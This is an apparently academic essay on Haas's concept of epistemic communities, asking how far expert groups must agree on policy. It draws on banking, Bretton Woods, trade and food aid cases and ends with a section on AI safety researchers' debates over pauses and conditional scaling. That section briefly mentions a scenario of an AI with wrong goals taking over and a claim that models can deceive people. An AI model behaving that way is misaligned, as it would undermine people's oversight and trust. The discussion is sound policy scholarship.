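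The supervisors were far from this agreement in the early 1980s, when several developing countries could not repay Western banks. According to Kapstein (1992), in *Between power and purpose*, central bankers shared a fear that a run on a single international bank could set off a worldwide crisis, which governments could contain only with a huge rescue. But they "did not initially agree on a policy project" to make the international payments system safer. Capital rules were one possible remedy. Another was an international corporation to insure deposits, which the economist Herbert Grubel had proposed in 1979.

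The central bankers therefore began with a shared aim, a shared belief about how a catastrophe could happen, and much the same job. That would give them a common policy enterprise on either the aim reading or the practice reading. Kapstein evidently thought they still lacked something, and a policy project is the only missing element he mentions in his abstract. This is probably the clearest evidence in the special issue against the aim reading, but it is not conclusive, because he does not say in the abstract that agreement on a project would have made them an epistemic community.

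The central bankers later agreed on a project, a uniform banking standard, but Kapstein still did not describe them as an epistemic community. He attributes the standard to the power of the United States and Britain and to their shared purpose. American and British regulators announced a joint proposal in January 1987, and the other countries on the Basel Committee, the supervisors' standing forum, then negotiated over a common standard. Foreign banks wanted to do business in New York and London, so their governments had good reason to care what American and British regulators required.

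Haas's theory is about persuasion, but a regulator may accept a capital ratio because two powerful countries want it and still doubt the reasons for it. Quillin notes that more than 100 countries had implemented the accord by the late 1990s, although it had no enforcement mechanism, and that regulators wanted to be seen enforcing it. The regulators agreed exactly on the instrument, but that is little evidence of what they believed.

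Zielinski, by contrast, treats the Basel central bankers as an epistemic community. He asks how their regular meetings at the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, helped them develop common normative beliefs. If the meetings did, the group may not have met the definition in 1982 but met it some years later. The community would then have produced the exact capital ratio, rather than being formed by agreement on it.

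### Economists before Bretton Woods

In July 1944, at Bretton Woods, 44 countries agreed on rules for exchange rates and on the creation of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. In *A World Economy Restored*, Ikenberry (1992) argues that British and American economists made the agreement possible. The best known were John Maynard Keynes of the British Treasury and Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury.

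The American and British governments first argued about trade. The US State Department wanted Britain to give up imperial preference, its system of lower tariffs within the empire. British officials feared unemployment and a shortage of foreign currency after the war. Keynes called an early American draft "the lunatic proposals of Mr. Hull", after the Secretary of State, Cordell Hull. The economists moved the talks to monetary arrangements, on which they agreed more.

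Ikenberry finds that the economists, trade experts and central bankers agreed on three things. They wanted stable currencies that people could exchange freely, with international agreement on any change in exchange rates. They wanted an international fund that would help governments through temporary shortages of foreign currency. And they thought governments should manage the movement of goods and capital in ways that protected full employment.

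The fund shows how these beliefs fitted together. Under the gold standard, a country that imported too much might have to raise interest rates and let unemployment grow until people bought fewer foreign goods. If it could borrow from the fund, it would have time to adjust without a recession and less reason to restrict trade.

Keynes and White disagreed about how generous the fund should be. Keynes proposed a clearing union that would manage $25 billion to $30 billion of a new international currency, the bancor. White proposed a smaller fund, made up of members' subscriptions. The choice mattered most to countries that exported more than they imported, as the United States did. White's plan would limit the United States' obligation to the amount it subscribed. Under Keynes's plan, it might have to accept bancors for its exports until other countries had spent nearly all of them. Keynes also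 wanted to tax the excess reserves of creditor countries, so that they would share the burden of correcting imbalances.

In July 1942 White told a British official that experts should not need to bargain, because the major countries had the same long-term interests. They were still bargaining in September 1943, when the British gave up the idea of unlimited liability for creditors. The British economist Lionel Robbins remembered the rest as a compromise between "essentially friendly negotiators". The final agreement was closer to White's plan on the size of the fund and the duties of creditors, but it gave members more freedom to change their exchange rates, as the British wanted.

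The economists shared an approach and the outline of an instrument, but its settings remained in dispute. Ikenberry thinks the dispute over the fund came more from the two countries' different circumstances than from different professional judgements. The historian Richard Gardner, whose account he cites, saw more of a clash between national interests. On either account, the economists' agreement was at least as specific as that of the ozone scientists before 1987.

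Even so, Ikenberry says the group "did not fully constitute an epistemic community", for three reasons. First, governments created it. Officials such as the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, recruited the economists, who became a transatlantic community only through the negotiations. Second, the economists shared a professional outlook but no set of causal scientific tenets or common economic doctrine, which made them "at best, a primitive epistemic community". Third, politicians listened to them mainly because their ideas bridged old political divisions. None of these reasons is that the group's policy agreement was too vague.

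His second reason matches Haas's requirement of shared causal beliefs. The third concerns why the economists had influence, so it has little bearing on whether they were a community. The first matches none of Haas's four criteria, but it raises a problem with the evidence. Morgenthau distrusted bankers and chose specialists who favoured government planning. Bankers with more traditional proposals stayed outside the group. John Williams, an economist who wanted to build on a 1936 currency agreement, attended the American planners' discussions but soon dropped out, perhaps because he did not accept the new thinking. When an official picks experts partly for their policy views, their agreement on policy is weak evidence that expertise led them to it.

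Cross, by contrast, calls these economists an influential epistemic community of "experts in and proponents of Keynesian economics". This is defensible, because Haas allows members to work in government and does not require a community to predate the negotiations it influences. But Cross does not argue for the classification or discuss Ikenberry's reservations. Her summary of the special issue also lists central bankers, whalers and environmentalists as epistemic communities. Kapstein did not make that claim about the bankers, and only the cetologists qualified in the whaling case. Her remark about the economists is therefore better evidence of how loosely scholars use the term than of a considered disagreement with Ikenberry.

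### Trade in services and food aid

Economists long paid little attention to international trade in services such as banking, insurance and telecommunications. Adam Smith had classed lawyers, clergymen and opera singers as unproductive, along with servants. By 1992, a widely used estimate put this trade at $700 billion (Drake and Nicolaidis, *Ideas, interests, and institutionalization*). Governments could not easily tax a foreign insurance policy at the border, but they could restrict it in other ways, such as by requiring factories to insure with local companies.

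Drake and Nicolaidis divide the epistemic community of services experts into two tiers. Prominent members of the first included Geza Feketekuty, an adviser to the US Trade Representative, and Mario Kakabadse of the secretariat of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed world trade. The second tier, which included many academics, developed and spread the ideas.

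The members persuaded governments that very different services had common trade properties, and that removing barriers other than tariffs could benefit both rich and poor countries. They also encouraged governments to negotiate within GATT. This gave governments a near-term direction and a place to start, as well as a new way of describing services.

There is little sign that the experts agreed on anything more specific. Drake and Nicolaidis credit them with specifying "a range of policy options", which suggests that they did not all back the same one. The legal scholar Philip Gold argued that services would need their own legal structure alongside GATT. Gary Sampson and Richard Snape tried to distinguish trade in services from foreign investment, a difference that would affect what an agreement had to cover. Juan Rada, who was active in a forum that linked the two tiers, asked whether conventional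 ideas about comparative advantage had become obsolete.

Government delegations had similar disputes. At the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), some delegations wanted to study services industry by industry, since each industry had its own regulations and social purposes. The United States insisted on studying barriers across all industries, because it feared that the other method would help governments exclude some industries. The OECD used both methods.

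Companies could want the same policy for other reasons. Feketekuty recalled that Pan American Airways may have been the first to see American trade legislation as a way to advance service companies' interests, because it wanted the right to carry mail abroad. An airline could support liberalisation without holding any theory of trade in services, so its support did not make it part of the community.

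The experts' influence faded once governments understood their interests and domestic groups had mobilised. After that, according to Drake and Nicolaidis, power and bargaining influenced governments' choices more than the experts did. This fits Haas's view that officials turn to experts when they are uncertain. A government that does not know whether it would gain from open insurance markets may ask an economist, but it has less need of one once it knows that its banks would gain and its insurers would lose.

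The experts' failure to agree on details may also have weakened them, although Drake and Nicolaidis do not give this as the reason. A detailed common plan would have given them something to defend during the bargaining, but governments could just as easily have attacked its details. The experts' shared approach was still enough for them to count as an epistemic community and to put services on the agenda.

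Food aid is a useful comparison because the policy changed over three decades. In an article in Haas's *Knowledge, Power, and International Policy Coordination* (1992), Raymond Hopkins studied a community of development specialists, agricultural economists and aid administrators. The rules of the 1950s encouraged rich countries to give surplus crops directly to hungry people, under short-term commitments that suited the donors. The specialists came to argue that this could make hunger worse, for example if free wheat lowers the local price and gives farmers less reason to plant their own.

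The food aid specialists proposed using food aid to support economic development and long-term food security, and the United States revised its programme along these lines in 1990. Haas says that Hopkins traces changes in the community's beliefs and links them to the reforms. The specialists could evidently change their recommendations without becoming a different community. This fits the instrument reading only if members changed their minds more or less together, which is unlikely because the reforms came gradually over decades.

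### The Delors Committee

In June 1988, the month before the Basel Committee published its accord, European Community leaders asked another committee made up mostly of central bankers to propose concrete stages towards economic and monetary union. Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, chaired the committee, which included the governors of the member countries' central banks.

The committee's 1989 report set out a three-stage programme. Governments would first coordinate their economic policies more closely, then set up a European system of central banks, and finally fix their exchange rates permanently, preferably with a single currency. The report was specific about institutions and their order but left many details open. It proposed a starting date only for the first stage, and it recommended limits on budget deficits without giving a figure. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992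 set the limit at 3 per cent of national income.

The political scientist Amy Verdun examined the committee under Haas's definition in a 1999 article, *The role of the Delors Committee in the creation of EMU*. As Cross reports, Verdun argued that these monetary experts were an epistemic community and were important to the creation of the monetary union. The committee could meet Haas's criteria because its members had recognised expertise in monetary policy and their report made stable prices the central aim of the new system. The report also gave a causal argument for limiting deficits, that uncontrolled national borrowing could undermine a common monetary policy. The three-stage plan would then be the policy enterprise, at the level of a programme.

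The plan is weaker evidence of a shared aim. European leaders had asked how to reach monetary union, so a governor could sign the plan without being sure that union was a good idea. Karl Otto Pöhl, president of the German central bank, had serious doubts about union but signed anyway. Experts can therefore agree on a detailed programme for a goal that some of them hardly want.

*Knowledge, power and monetary bargaining* also treats central bankers as an epistemic community in European monetary cooperation, but finds that underlying structural factors largely explain the content of the Maastricht Treaty. This limits how much influence over the treaty can be credited to the bankers, but doesn't affect whether they were an epistemic community.

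| Group | Most specific policy they shared | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Central bankers, early 1980s | The aim of preventing a banking collapse | Kapstein does not call them an epistemic community |
| Basel Committee, 1988 | A capital rule with exact settings | Kapstein does not, Zielinski does |
| Bretton Woods economists | An international fund, in outline | Ikenberry says not fully, Cross says yes |
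| Services experts | Removal of barriers through GATT talks | Drake and Nicolaidis call them one |
| Food aid specialists | Aid that supports development | Hopkins calls them one |
| Delors Committee, 1989 | A three-stage programme | Verdun calls it one |

The services experts counted as an epistemic community without agreeing precisely, while for Kapstein the Basel Committee did not count despite agreeing on an exact capital rule. The Delors Committee is doubtful evidence for a stricter requirement, because it is hard to explain why its programme would qualify central bankers when an exact capital rule did not. Some of the same people were involved in both efforts, including Robin Leigh-Pemberton, governor of the Bank of England, who helped bring about the Anglo-American proposal on bank capital and signed the Delors report.

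The scholars seem to have used different tests. Kapstein emphasised that the bankers had no common project at the start and that two powerful countries then drove the agreement. Ikenberry objected that governments had brought together the economists he studied. That objection would also count against the Delors Committee, since European leaders created it and set its task.

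## Arguments for stricter and looser requirements

Haas's wording and the case studies allow several readings of the policy enterprise, so the choice between them depends partly on what the concept is for. It also depends on whether a reading makes the fourth criterion add something to the other three without excluding the groups Haas wanted to study.

### Explaining why one policy won

The main argument for a strict requirement is based on the concept's purpose. Haas wanted to explain the "substantive nature" of the policies that governments coordinate, which he thought many theories of power did not explain. To explain why a government chose one policy over another, a researcher has to identify something that favoured the chosen policy. A group that agrees only on an aim favours neither policy, so it seems that an epistemic community must agree on more than that.

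Suppose ten chemists all want to save the ozone layer. Five advise ministers to ban the production of CFCs, and five advise them to let companies cut production voluntarily. If the government chooses a ban, the chemists' shared goal does not explain the choice. The advice of the five who favored a ban might explain it, but then only those five seem to be the epistemic community.

One reply is that experts also influence policy before anyone chooses between finished proposals. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". He also draws on Herbert Simon's idea that organisations usually "satisfice", accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. An official who works like this may never consider an option that her advisers leave out. If all ten chemists tell her that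 only lower emissions will help, they narrow her choice, even though they disagree about how to lower them.

The reply is correct but only partly answers the argument. The chemists' shared advice explains why the government tried to reduce emissions, but not why it preferred a ban to voluntary cuts. A group's agreement can explain a policy only in as much detail as its members agree on. A community that shared an approach can be enough to explain why the superpowers negotiated limits on weapons, but a historian who asks why they limited missile defences in particular needs a community that agreed on that instrument.

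The argument also leaves out part of what a loosely united group has in common. The ten chemists could rule out other remedies because they shared causal beliefs, which Haas's second criterion already requires. A group that meets his first three criteria therefore always shares more than an aim, and it can help explain policy even on the reading that requires only a shared aim for the policy enterprise.

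Dunlop also wants the concept to explain less. She regards the international agreements in Haas's studies as extreme examples of expert influence, since epistemic communities are rarely active when governments make or carry out the final decision. She thinks researchers should look mainly at what officials learn. For example, a minister might learn from chemists that CFCs destroy ozone, even if the chemists disagree with each other about a ban. If the concept should explain this kind of learning, there is much less reason to require that experts agree on policy instruments. But officials can also learn which policy to prefer, and Haas clearly hoped to explain policies as well as beliefs.

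Finally, a group can agree on a detailed policy and fail to get it adopted. Löblová (2018), in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, describes Czech specialists in health technology assessment (HTA), which evaluates the medical, economic and other effects of treatments, often to help governments decide which ones to pay for. The specialists wanted their government to make HTA a formal part of the health system, but it did not. Löblová still counts them as an epistemic community. A defender of the strict requirement can accept this by requiring only that a community's agreement could explain a policy if the government followed its advice.

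### Communities that argued about measures

Experts who work on a current policy problem usually argue about measures, because new evidence and proposals keep arriving. On the instrument reading, a group would stop being an epistemic community whenever its members began to disagree about measures. Yet Haas counted both the ozone scientists and the services experts as epistemic communities, although the ozone scientists probably had not agreed on the size of cuts before 1987 and the services experts offered governments a range of options. A requirement that excludes these groups is probably too strict.

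A strict reader could answer that some of the accepted cases are mistakes, and the loose usage that Dunlop found in later research partly supports this. The answer is less convincing for the cases in the special issue, because Haas both wrote the definition and decided which groups met it. If the instrument reading excludes most of those groups, it is better described as a proposal to change the concept. The change might still be worth making, but its supporters would have to show that it leads to better explanations.

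Löblová's specialists show that experts can meet the instrument reading. She defines epistemic communities as groups of experts with a common policy goal derived from their shared knowledge, and "goal" sounds more definite than Haas's "enterprise". The HTA specialists she studied shared the goal of getting governments to use HTA, which is an instrument. Löblová adds that their exchanges allowed for "debate and disagreement".

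She attributes to them the belief that public budgets should cover only treatments that are effective, "or cost-effective", which leaves room for a large dispute. A drug that gives patients two more months of life for €200,000 is effective, but many health economists would not consider it cost-effective. Two specialists could therefore campaign together for an HTA agency and disagree about whether it should approve the drug. The instrument reading is plausible for a group like this, as long as it does not also require agreement on settings.

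The aim reading has the opposite problem, because it counts opponents as members of the same community. Dunlop cites research by Jeremy Youde on South Africa, where an epistemic community and a "counter-epistemic community" had fundamentally different explanations of AIDS and recommended radically different policies. Members of both groups presumably wanted fewer people to die, so a fourth criterion that required only this aim would not separate them. A defender of the aim reading can reply that the criterion doesn't have to separate them, because their different causal beliefs already do.

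That reply makes the fourth criterion nearly redundant, because people who share the same values and account of what causes a problem will almost always share the aim of solving it.

Even on a loose reading, the fourth criterion could still exclude experts who have no policy enterprise at all. On Litfin's account, some ozone researchers took no position on policy, though they may have shared Rowland's values and causal beliefs. The criterion would then separate experts who apply their knowledge to policy from those who only publish it. But it would test whether experts take part in policymaking rather than how far they agree.

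### Whether shared beliefs already settle policy

Haas's first three criteria may already determine how far members will agree on policy. Members who share values should rank outcomes in the same order, those who share causal beliefs linking actions to outcomes should expect the same results from each policy, and those who share tests of validity should respond to new evidence in the same way. Members who meet all three criteria should therefore rank policies alike, so a lasting disagreement over instruments would suggest that they do not meet one of them.

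In one of Haas's examples, shared knowledge seems to have settled the policy. Research on international commodity agreements, which try to manage trade in goods such as coffee or tin, led to a consensus that cooperation would not produce joint gains. Efforts to coordinate policy then collapsed. Haas concluded that experts' influence leads to coordination only if their causal beliefs imply a need for it.

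The argument is valid if "share" means assigning identical probabilities and values to outcomes. An action's expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability if the action is taken. Two people who use the same probabilities and values, and who always choose the action with the highest expected value, must rank all actions in the same order. But Haas requires only that members share beliefs, and people can do that while differing over probabilities, risk and politics.

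Suppose a ban on CFCs would cost 30 units and prevent any serious damage to the ozone layer, and that such damage would cost 100 (all numbers in these examples are invented). The ban has the lower expected cost if the probability of damage without it is above 30 per cent. A chemist who puts that probability at 40 per cent will support the ban and one who puts it at 20 per cent will oppose it, even though both accept that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone. If differing estimates are enough to fail the second criterion, hardly any group of experts will meet it.

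Shared tests of validity should bring the two chemists' views closer as evidence comes in. Suppose they make a measurement that is five times as likely if serious damage is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply her odds of serious damage by five. The first chemist's odds rise from 2:3 to 10:3, a probability of 77 per cent, and the second's rise from 1:4 to 5:4, or 56 per cent. They still disagree about the probability, but both now support the ban.

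If the two chemists saw many such measurements and still disagreed about the ban, they would probably be judging evidence differently. Some fields produce little evidence of this kind. As Cross notes, the arms controllers could not test their theory of how a nuclear war might start. In a field like that, people who share all three kinds of belief can disagree about policy instruments for decades.

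**Attitudes to risk.** Suppose both chemists put the probability of damage at 20 per cent. Without a ban, the expected loss is 20, which is less than the ban's certain cost of 30. A chemist who wants to minimise the expected loss will oppose the ban. A more cautious colleague may accept its cost to avoid a 20 per cent chance of losing 100.

Whether the two chemists share principled beliefs depends on how detailed such beliefs have to be. If the beliefs include how much risk a society should accept, the chemists differ in their values and the entailment argument still holds. But Haas describes principled beliefs only as a value-based rationale for acting, and the belief that governments should prevent lasting environmental damage would give both chemists such a rationale.

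Research on real experts partly supports the argument. Dunlop cites a survey by Mitchell and colleagues, which found that the policy preferences of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union varied with their left-right political values and their national context. The effect of values fits the argument. The effect of national context is harder to classify because it could come from differences in values, information or political conditions. Dunlop also studied European and American experts on growth hormones for cattle. Here too, disagreement over policy accompanied a more basic disagreement. The experts interpreted the same evidence differently, and governments used their interpretations to justify different policies.

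**Political feasibility.** Suppose a full ban would prevent 100 units of damage and a partial ban 50. One chemist gives the full ban a 30 per cent chance of passing parliament and the partial ban an 80 per cent chance. She expects to prevent 30 units by proposing the full ban and 40 by proposing the partial ban, so she recommends the partial ban. Her colleague agrees with her about everything except the full ban's chances, which he puts at 50 per cent. He expects to prevent 50 units by proposing the full ban, so he recommends that instead.

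This is a counterexample to the entailment argument. The causal beliefs Haas requires concern problems in the members' own domain, and atmospheric chemists have no special knowledge of parliament. The two can share every belief he requires and still recommend different instruments. Dunlop notes that expert groups may refine their position to gain access to officials, so a published recommendation can partly reflect what the group thinks officials will accept.

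| Source of the dispute | Does another criterion fail? | What a researcher could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Only if the estimates imply different accounts of the problem, or stay apart despite strong evidence | What evidence would change your mind? |
| Attitude to risk | Only if principled beliefs include how much risk to accept | What would you pay to avoid a one-in-five chance of disaster? |
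| Political feasibility | No | Which measure would you choose if the decision were yours alone? |

A lasting dispute over instruments is a reason to look for a deeper disagreement, but not proof of one. A dispute over the approach is stronger evidence. If one chemist wants international limits on CFCs and another opposes all regulation because she puts the probability of damage at 2 per cent, it is hard to argue that they agree about what CFCs do. Experts who meet the first three criteria should usually share an approach but may well differ on instruments. This supports reading the fourth criterion as requiring only a shared approach, but it also means that the criterion would mostly serve as a check on the other three.

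### Choosing members by the policy they back

Suppose 22 of the 40 chemists advising a government favour a ban on CFCs and the other 18 oppose it. A researcher who identifies the community by its support for the ban will count 22 members and report that they were unanimous. If the government then bans CFCs, it will look as though united experts persuaded it, when it actually sided with a small majority of its advisers, perhaps for reasons of its own.

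The instrument reading is the most exposed to this circularity because it makes support for particular measures part of the definition. A researcher who defines a group by the policy it supports can still study whether the government followed the group's advice, because the definition does not settle that question. But she cannot present the members' agreement on that policy as a finding, or use it as evidence that shared knowledge led them to support it.

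Löblová (2016), in *Halted Diffusion*, makes a common policy goal part of the definition of an epistemic community, so it is no surprise that the health technology assessment (HTA) communities in Poland and the Czech Republic both wanted an HTA agency. Her finding, which the definition does not guarantee, is that Poland established one in 2005 and the Czech Republic did not. By including a failure, she also avoids studying only groups that got what they wanted.

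Haas suggests several ways to find members without asking which policy they support. A researcher can look for names that recur on lists of delegates to intergovernmental meetings, or for people who wrote background reports or briefed diplomats. The researcher can then establish these people's beliefs from early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches, biographical accounts and interviews.

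Some of these sources are less independent of policy than others. Governments choose their delegates and may choose people who already agree with them. Dunlop distinguishes communities that form on their own from "governmental" ones, whose members officials sometimes select to justify a decision they have already made. A list of delegates could therefore reflect the government's preferences. Early publications are less likely to have this problem, particularly if they came out before anyone had proposed the policy.

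A researcher could start with everyone who has published recognised research on the problem, including those who never advise governments. She would group them by their values, causal beliefs and tests of validity, and only then record which policies each supported, if any. The study would then show whether the members of a group agreed on policy. To judge a group's influence, Haas recommends comparing countries where it was active with countries where it was not, and looking for credible alternatives that governments would otherwise have considered.

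This method is easiest to use with the practice reading, because an outsider can see who studies the ozone layer and briefs ministers about it without knowing what they recommend. She can therefore apply all four criteria before she looks at policy preferences. On the approach and instrument readings, she has to apply the fourth criterion last.

### Communities of practice

Emanuel Adler, who had studied the arms controllers, later moved towards the view that shared work matters more than shared policy. According to Cross, Adler and the political scientist Vincent Pouliot proposed in 2011 to treat epistemic communities as one kind of "community of practice". They define practices as patterned, meaningful actions that knowledgeable people carry out in a particular organisational setting. A practice can be as large as war or diplomacy, or as small as an everyday exchange between colleagues,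 depending on what a researcher wants to explain.

One argument for defining the enterprise by shared practices rather than agreed policies is that experts influence policy largely through what they do together, such as building models, writing assessments and briefing officials. These activities can continue for years while the policies that members recommend change or conflict, so making membership depend on policy agreement would be a mistake. Haas's formal definition includes "common practices", which fits this view.

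Cross objects that the broader idea loses what is distinctive about epistemic communities. People in a community of practice may not know they are in one. They may share no motive, let alone specific policy goals, and they need not deliberate, coordinate or think of themselves as a group. She also thinks researchers who focus on practices tend to neglect the people involved and how united or successful they are.

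Cross's objection is convincing against replacing one concept with the other. Two trade negotiators on opposite sides of a dispute use the same procedures and may have had the same training, but they are trying to defeat each other's proposals. The objection is weaker against the practice reading of Haas's fourth criterion, because that reading keeps the other three. Experts who share values, causal beliefs and tests of validity as well as their daily work have much more in common than the two negotiators. Cross can still object that Haas called the enterprise a policy enterprise, and that common work without a common policy goal does not fit the name.

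Some of Cross's examples fit the practice reading fairly well. She counts certain networks of diplomats as epistemic communities, including the member states' ambassadors to the European Union. In her account, they consider it a success to reach a compromise that brings states together on a common concern. This standard combines an aim with a way of working, and the resulting policy can differ from meeting to meeting. Yet Cross also writes that members of an epistemic community must form the same goals about what should be done. The ambassadors meet that condition only if reaching a compromise counts as a policy goal.

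### Cohesion and influence

Cross thinks epistemic communities vary in strength, and she expects more cohesive ones to have more influence because they can present a single position and officials tend to see expert consensus as legitimate. She proposes measuring cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, and whether they share professional norms and a culture. She sets no minimum for any of these, and a community can be weak on some if it is strong on others.

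Cross's evidence comes mainly from Europe. The ambassadors receive instructions from their governments, which can punish them for disobeying, so they have reason to bargain hard. She finds that they instead try to persuade one another, then argue for the agreed position with their own governments. Senior officers on EU military bodies behave similarly. If an officer's government gives him a firm position that conflicts with the consensus, he often skips the meeting and sends a deputy to read out the instructions. Members of the EU Military Committee told Cross in 2009 that they had no trouble agreeing on their advice, and they helped write a 2005 plan for European defence that member states accepted.

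These examples show that close professional ties can change how people behave in a committee, but they are weaker evidence that cohesion causes influence. The ambassadors and officers hold official posts with direct access to decision-makers, which would give them influence even if they were less united. Influence may also make a group more cohesive, since people enjoy working with colleagues whose advice governments accept. Cross presents the link as a hypothesis and leaves most of the testing to later research.

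Löblová points to a different explanation in *Halted Diffusion*, which draws on documents and 77 interviews with people involved in health policy. She concluded that the most important condition for success was whether decision-makers wanted expert advice. In Poland, HTA specialists trained officials, and leading specialists gained influence in the health ministry. The minister needed help with an EU directive and with defining a basic package of health services. Czech specialists pursued the same goal during a debate from 2011 to 2013, but policymakers there had little interest in their advice.

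Two countries are too few to rule out cohesion as a cause. The Polish community had existed since about 2002, three years before the agency was created, while the Czech one formed only around 2011 and had little time to develop close ties. In her later article, Löblová lists low cohesion among several possible reasons why HTA took so long to become official EU policy, and leaves it to further research to decide between them.

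Cohesion could also make a community worse at its job. Haas observed that members' ties give them moral support when their beliefs are unpopular and discourage them from recanting later. He also expected members to withdraw advice that new findings had undermined, but a scientist may find this harder if it means breaking with close friends. Officials cannot easily tell whether the members of a united group were persuaded by the evidence or by each other.

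Cross's measure of cohesion does not include agreement on policy. It describes conditions that make agreement likely, but a group with excellent training and frequent meetings could still be split over a ban. The measure may help a researcher predict influence, but it does not show whether a group meets Haas's fourth criterion.

Cross herself kept the idea of a threshold. In *The Limits of Epistemic Communities* (2015), she examines two EU bodies staffed by security experts, the European Defence Agency and the EU Intelligence Analysis Centre, and concludes that neither was an epistemic community or contained one. She calls such groups "fundamentally different kinds of actors", not just weak communities.

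Cross suggests three signs that a group counts as an epistemic community. The group achieves more than its formal role requires, its members know each other from earlier jobs or informal meetings, and they have a professional culture of their own. A researcher can look for all three without choosing a policy in advance, which avoids the circularity of selecting members by the measures they support. But Cross's evidence for the first sign includes persuading others to adopt new initiatives. If a group has to be persuasive to count as a community, a study of whether communities are persuasive will be biased towards finding that they are.

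The third sign suggests that a shared aim is not enough. Cross expects an epistemic community to reach common positions that are more than the lowest common denominator, and when experts disagree about most measures, the aim is often all they have in common. She does not say how much more a community needs.

The two agencies do not help to answer that either. According to Cross, the defence agency's roughly 130 professional staff worked in a formal hierarchy and coordinated what member states already wanted, while the intelligence centre's 80 or so experts came from a profession that values secrecy over open discussion. Both groups failed to qualify as epistemic communities because they did not pursue a policy of their own, not because their members disagreed about policy.

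## What AI safety researchers agree and disagree on

AI safety researchers pursue policies of their own, which Cross found missing in the two EU agencies. They sign open letters, draft treaties and advise governments and companies, often on opposing sides. They agree most on the aim and testing, and least on the policy programme.

### The aim of avoiding a catastrophe

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement for people to sign, calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists four leaders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, among the signers, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

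The sentence named no policy measure, so people could sign it whether they wanted to ban the technology or build it carefully. They could also disagree about the size of the risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field quotes estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe ranging from 99 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Someone who shares LeCun's view has little reason to sign, but a researcher who puts the risk at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 90 per cent both have reason to sign.

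Researchers also worry about different catastrophes. Of the 17 experts McLean interviewed in 2023 and early 2024, seven broadly accepted a scenario where an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean did not raise every topic in every interview, so the other eight may have held either view, or none. Some experts worried more about extreme inequality, or about people gradually losing influence over their own institutions. A test that catches a deceptive model would help prevent a takeover but do little about inequality.

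The International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026 are more detailed. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, chaired both, and governments nominated experts to advise on them. The reports review the evidence on what AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how developers could reduce it, but they do not recommend policies. The international ozone assessment of 1986 took the same approach. The reports are good evidence that experts with different politics can describe the risks together, but they provide almost no evidence about which programme those experts prefer.

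*What Is AI Safety?* finds no consensus on what the field covers, so even its aim is disputed at the edges. This matters less among people who work on severe harm from advanced AI, because nearly all of them want to prevent that harm, whatever else they think the field covers.

### The case for a pause

Supporters of a pause want developers to stop making the most capable systems more capable. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The signers wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such a system safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported doing so. The following month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest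 AI safety organisations, published a draft international agreement under which governments would cap the computing used to train AI and track the specialised chips that training requires.

These two proposals differ in their level of detail. The October statement gives one instrument (a ban) and two conditions for lifting it, but it does not explain how anyone would enforce the ban or measure scientific agreement. The MIRI draft sets out a programme and specifies some of its settings. The proposals also differ in scope, because someone could support a ban on superintelligence and still want companies to keep improving present-day models for years.

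Common Dreams reports that an American bill announced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a halt to "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules. In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68 per cent supported the proposal, but safety researchers may well see it differently.

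Several experts McLean interviewed thought the field had been wrong to advocate a pause. Others thought its mistake had been to support the leading AI companies, which had encouraged a race. McLean approached people at MIRI, but none was available, so the interviews probably understate support for stopping.

Amodei has objected to a pause for different reasons at different times. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By September 2026, he thought researchers could use extra time to study the problem directly, because models could now deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, but he still did not want to stop development.

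### The case for scaling under conditions

Supporters of conditional scaling would let developers keep building more capable systems as long as they can show that each one is safe enough. Most leading AI companies have published safety frameworks along these lines. In these frameworks, a company names the abilities it considers dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards if a model has them.

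*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would apply such a condition to a whole industry. Developers would test each model for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause similar work. They would then analyse the problem, add safeguards and resume only once they had met agreed safety thresholds. The proposal contrasts this with earlier calls for a temporary moratorium, which did not depend on any test result.

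Someone has to decide whether a model has failed, which is a weakness the scheme shares with company frameworks. Under its framework, OpenAI would arrange outside tests of its safeguards if it judged that a deployment warranted them and if good testers were available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concludes that this testing appears to be optional. Two researchers could therefore both support conditional scaling while one trusts the companies to apply the conditions and the other wants a regulator to do it.

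Amodei's most recent proposal moves some of these decisions outside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he lists five elements for American legislation:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with the same kind of access as employees
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement
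- measures to pace progress across the industry

He calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

A pause and conditional scaling both have conditions, so they are more alike than they sound as slogans. The October 2025 signers would let development resume once scientists agreed it was safe, and Amodei would stop it if safety proved impossible. The two policies differ over what developers should do while nobody knows whether the next system is safe. Under a pause, they wait until someone shows that it is, whereas under conditional scaling they continue until someone finds a problem. The policies would often lead to the same decision if tests were quick and reliable, but tests are neither, so a great deal depends on whether safety or danger has to be proved.

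### The case for a national lead

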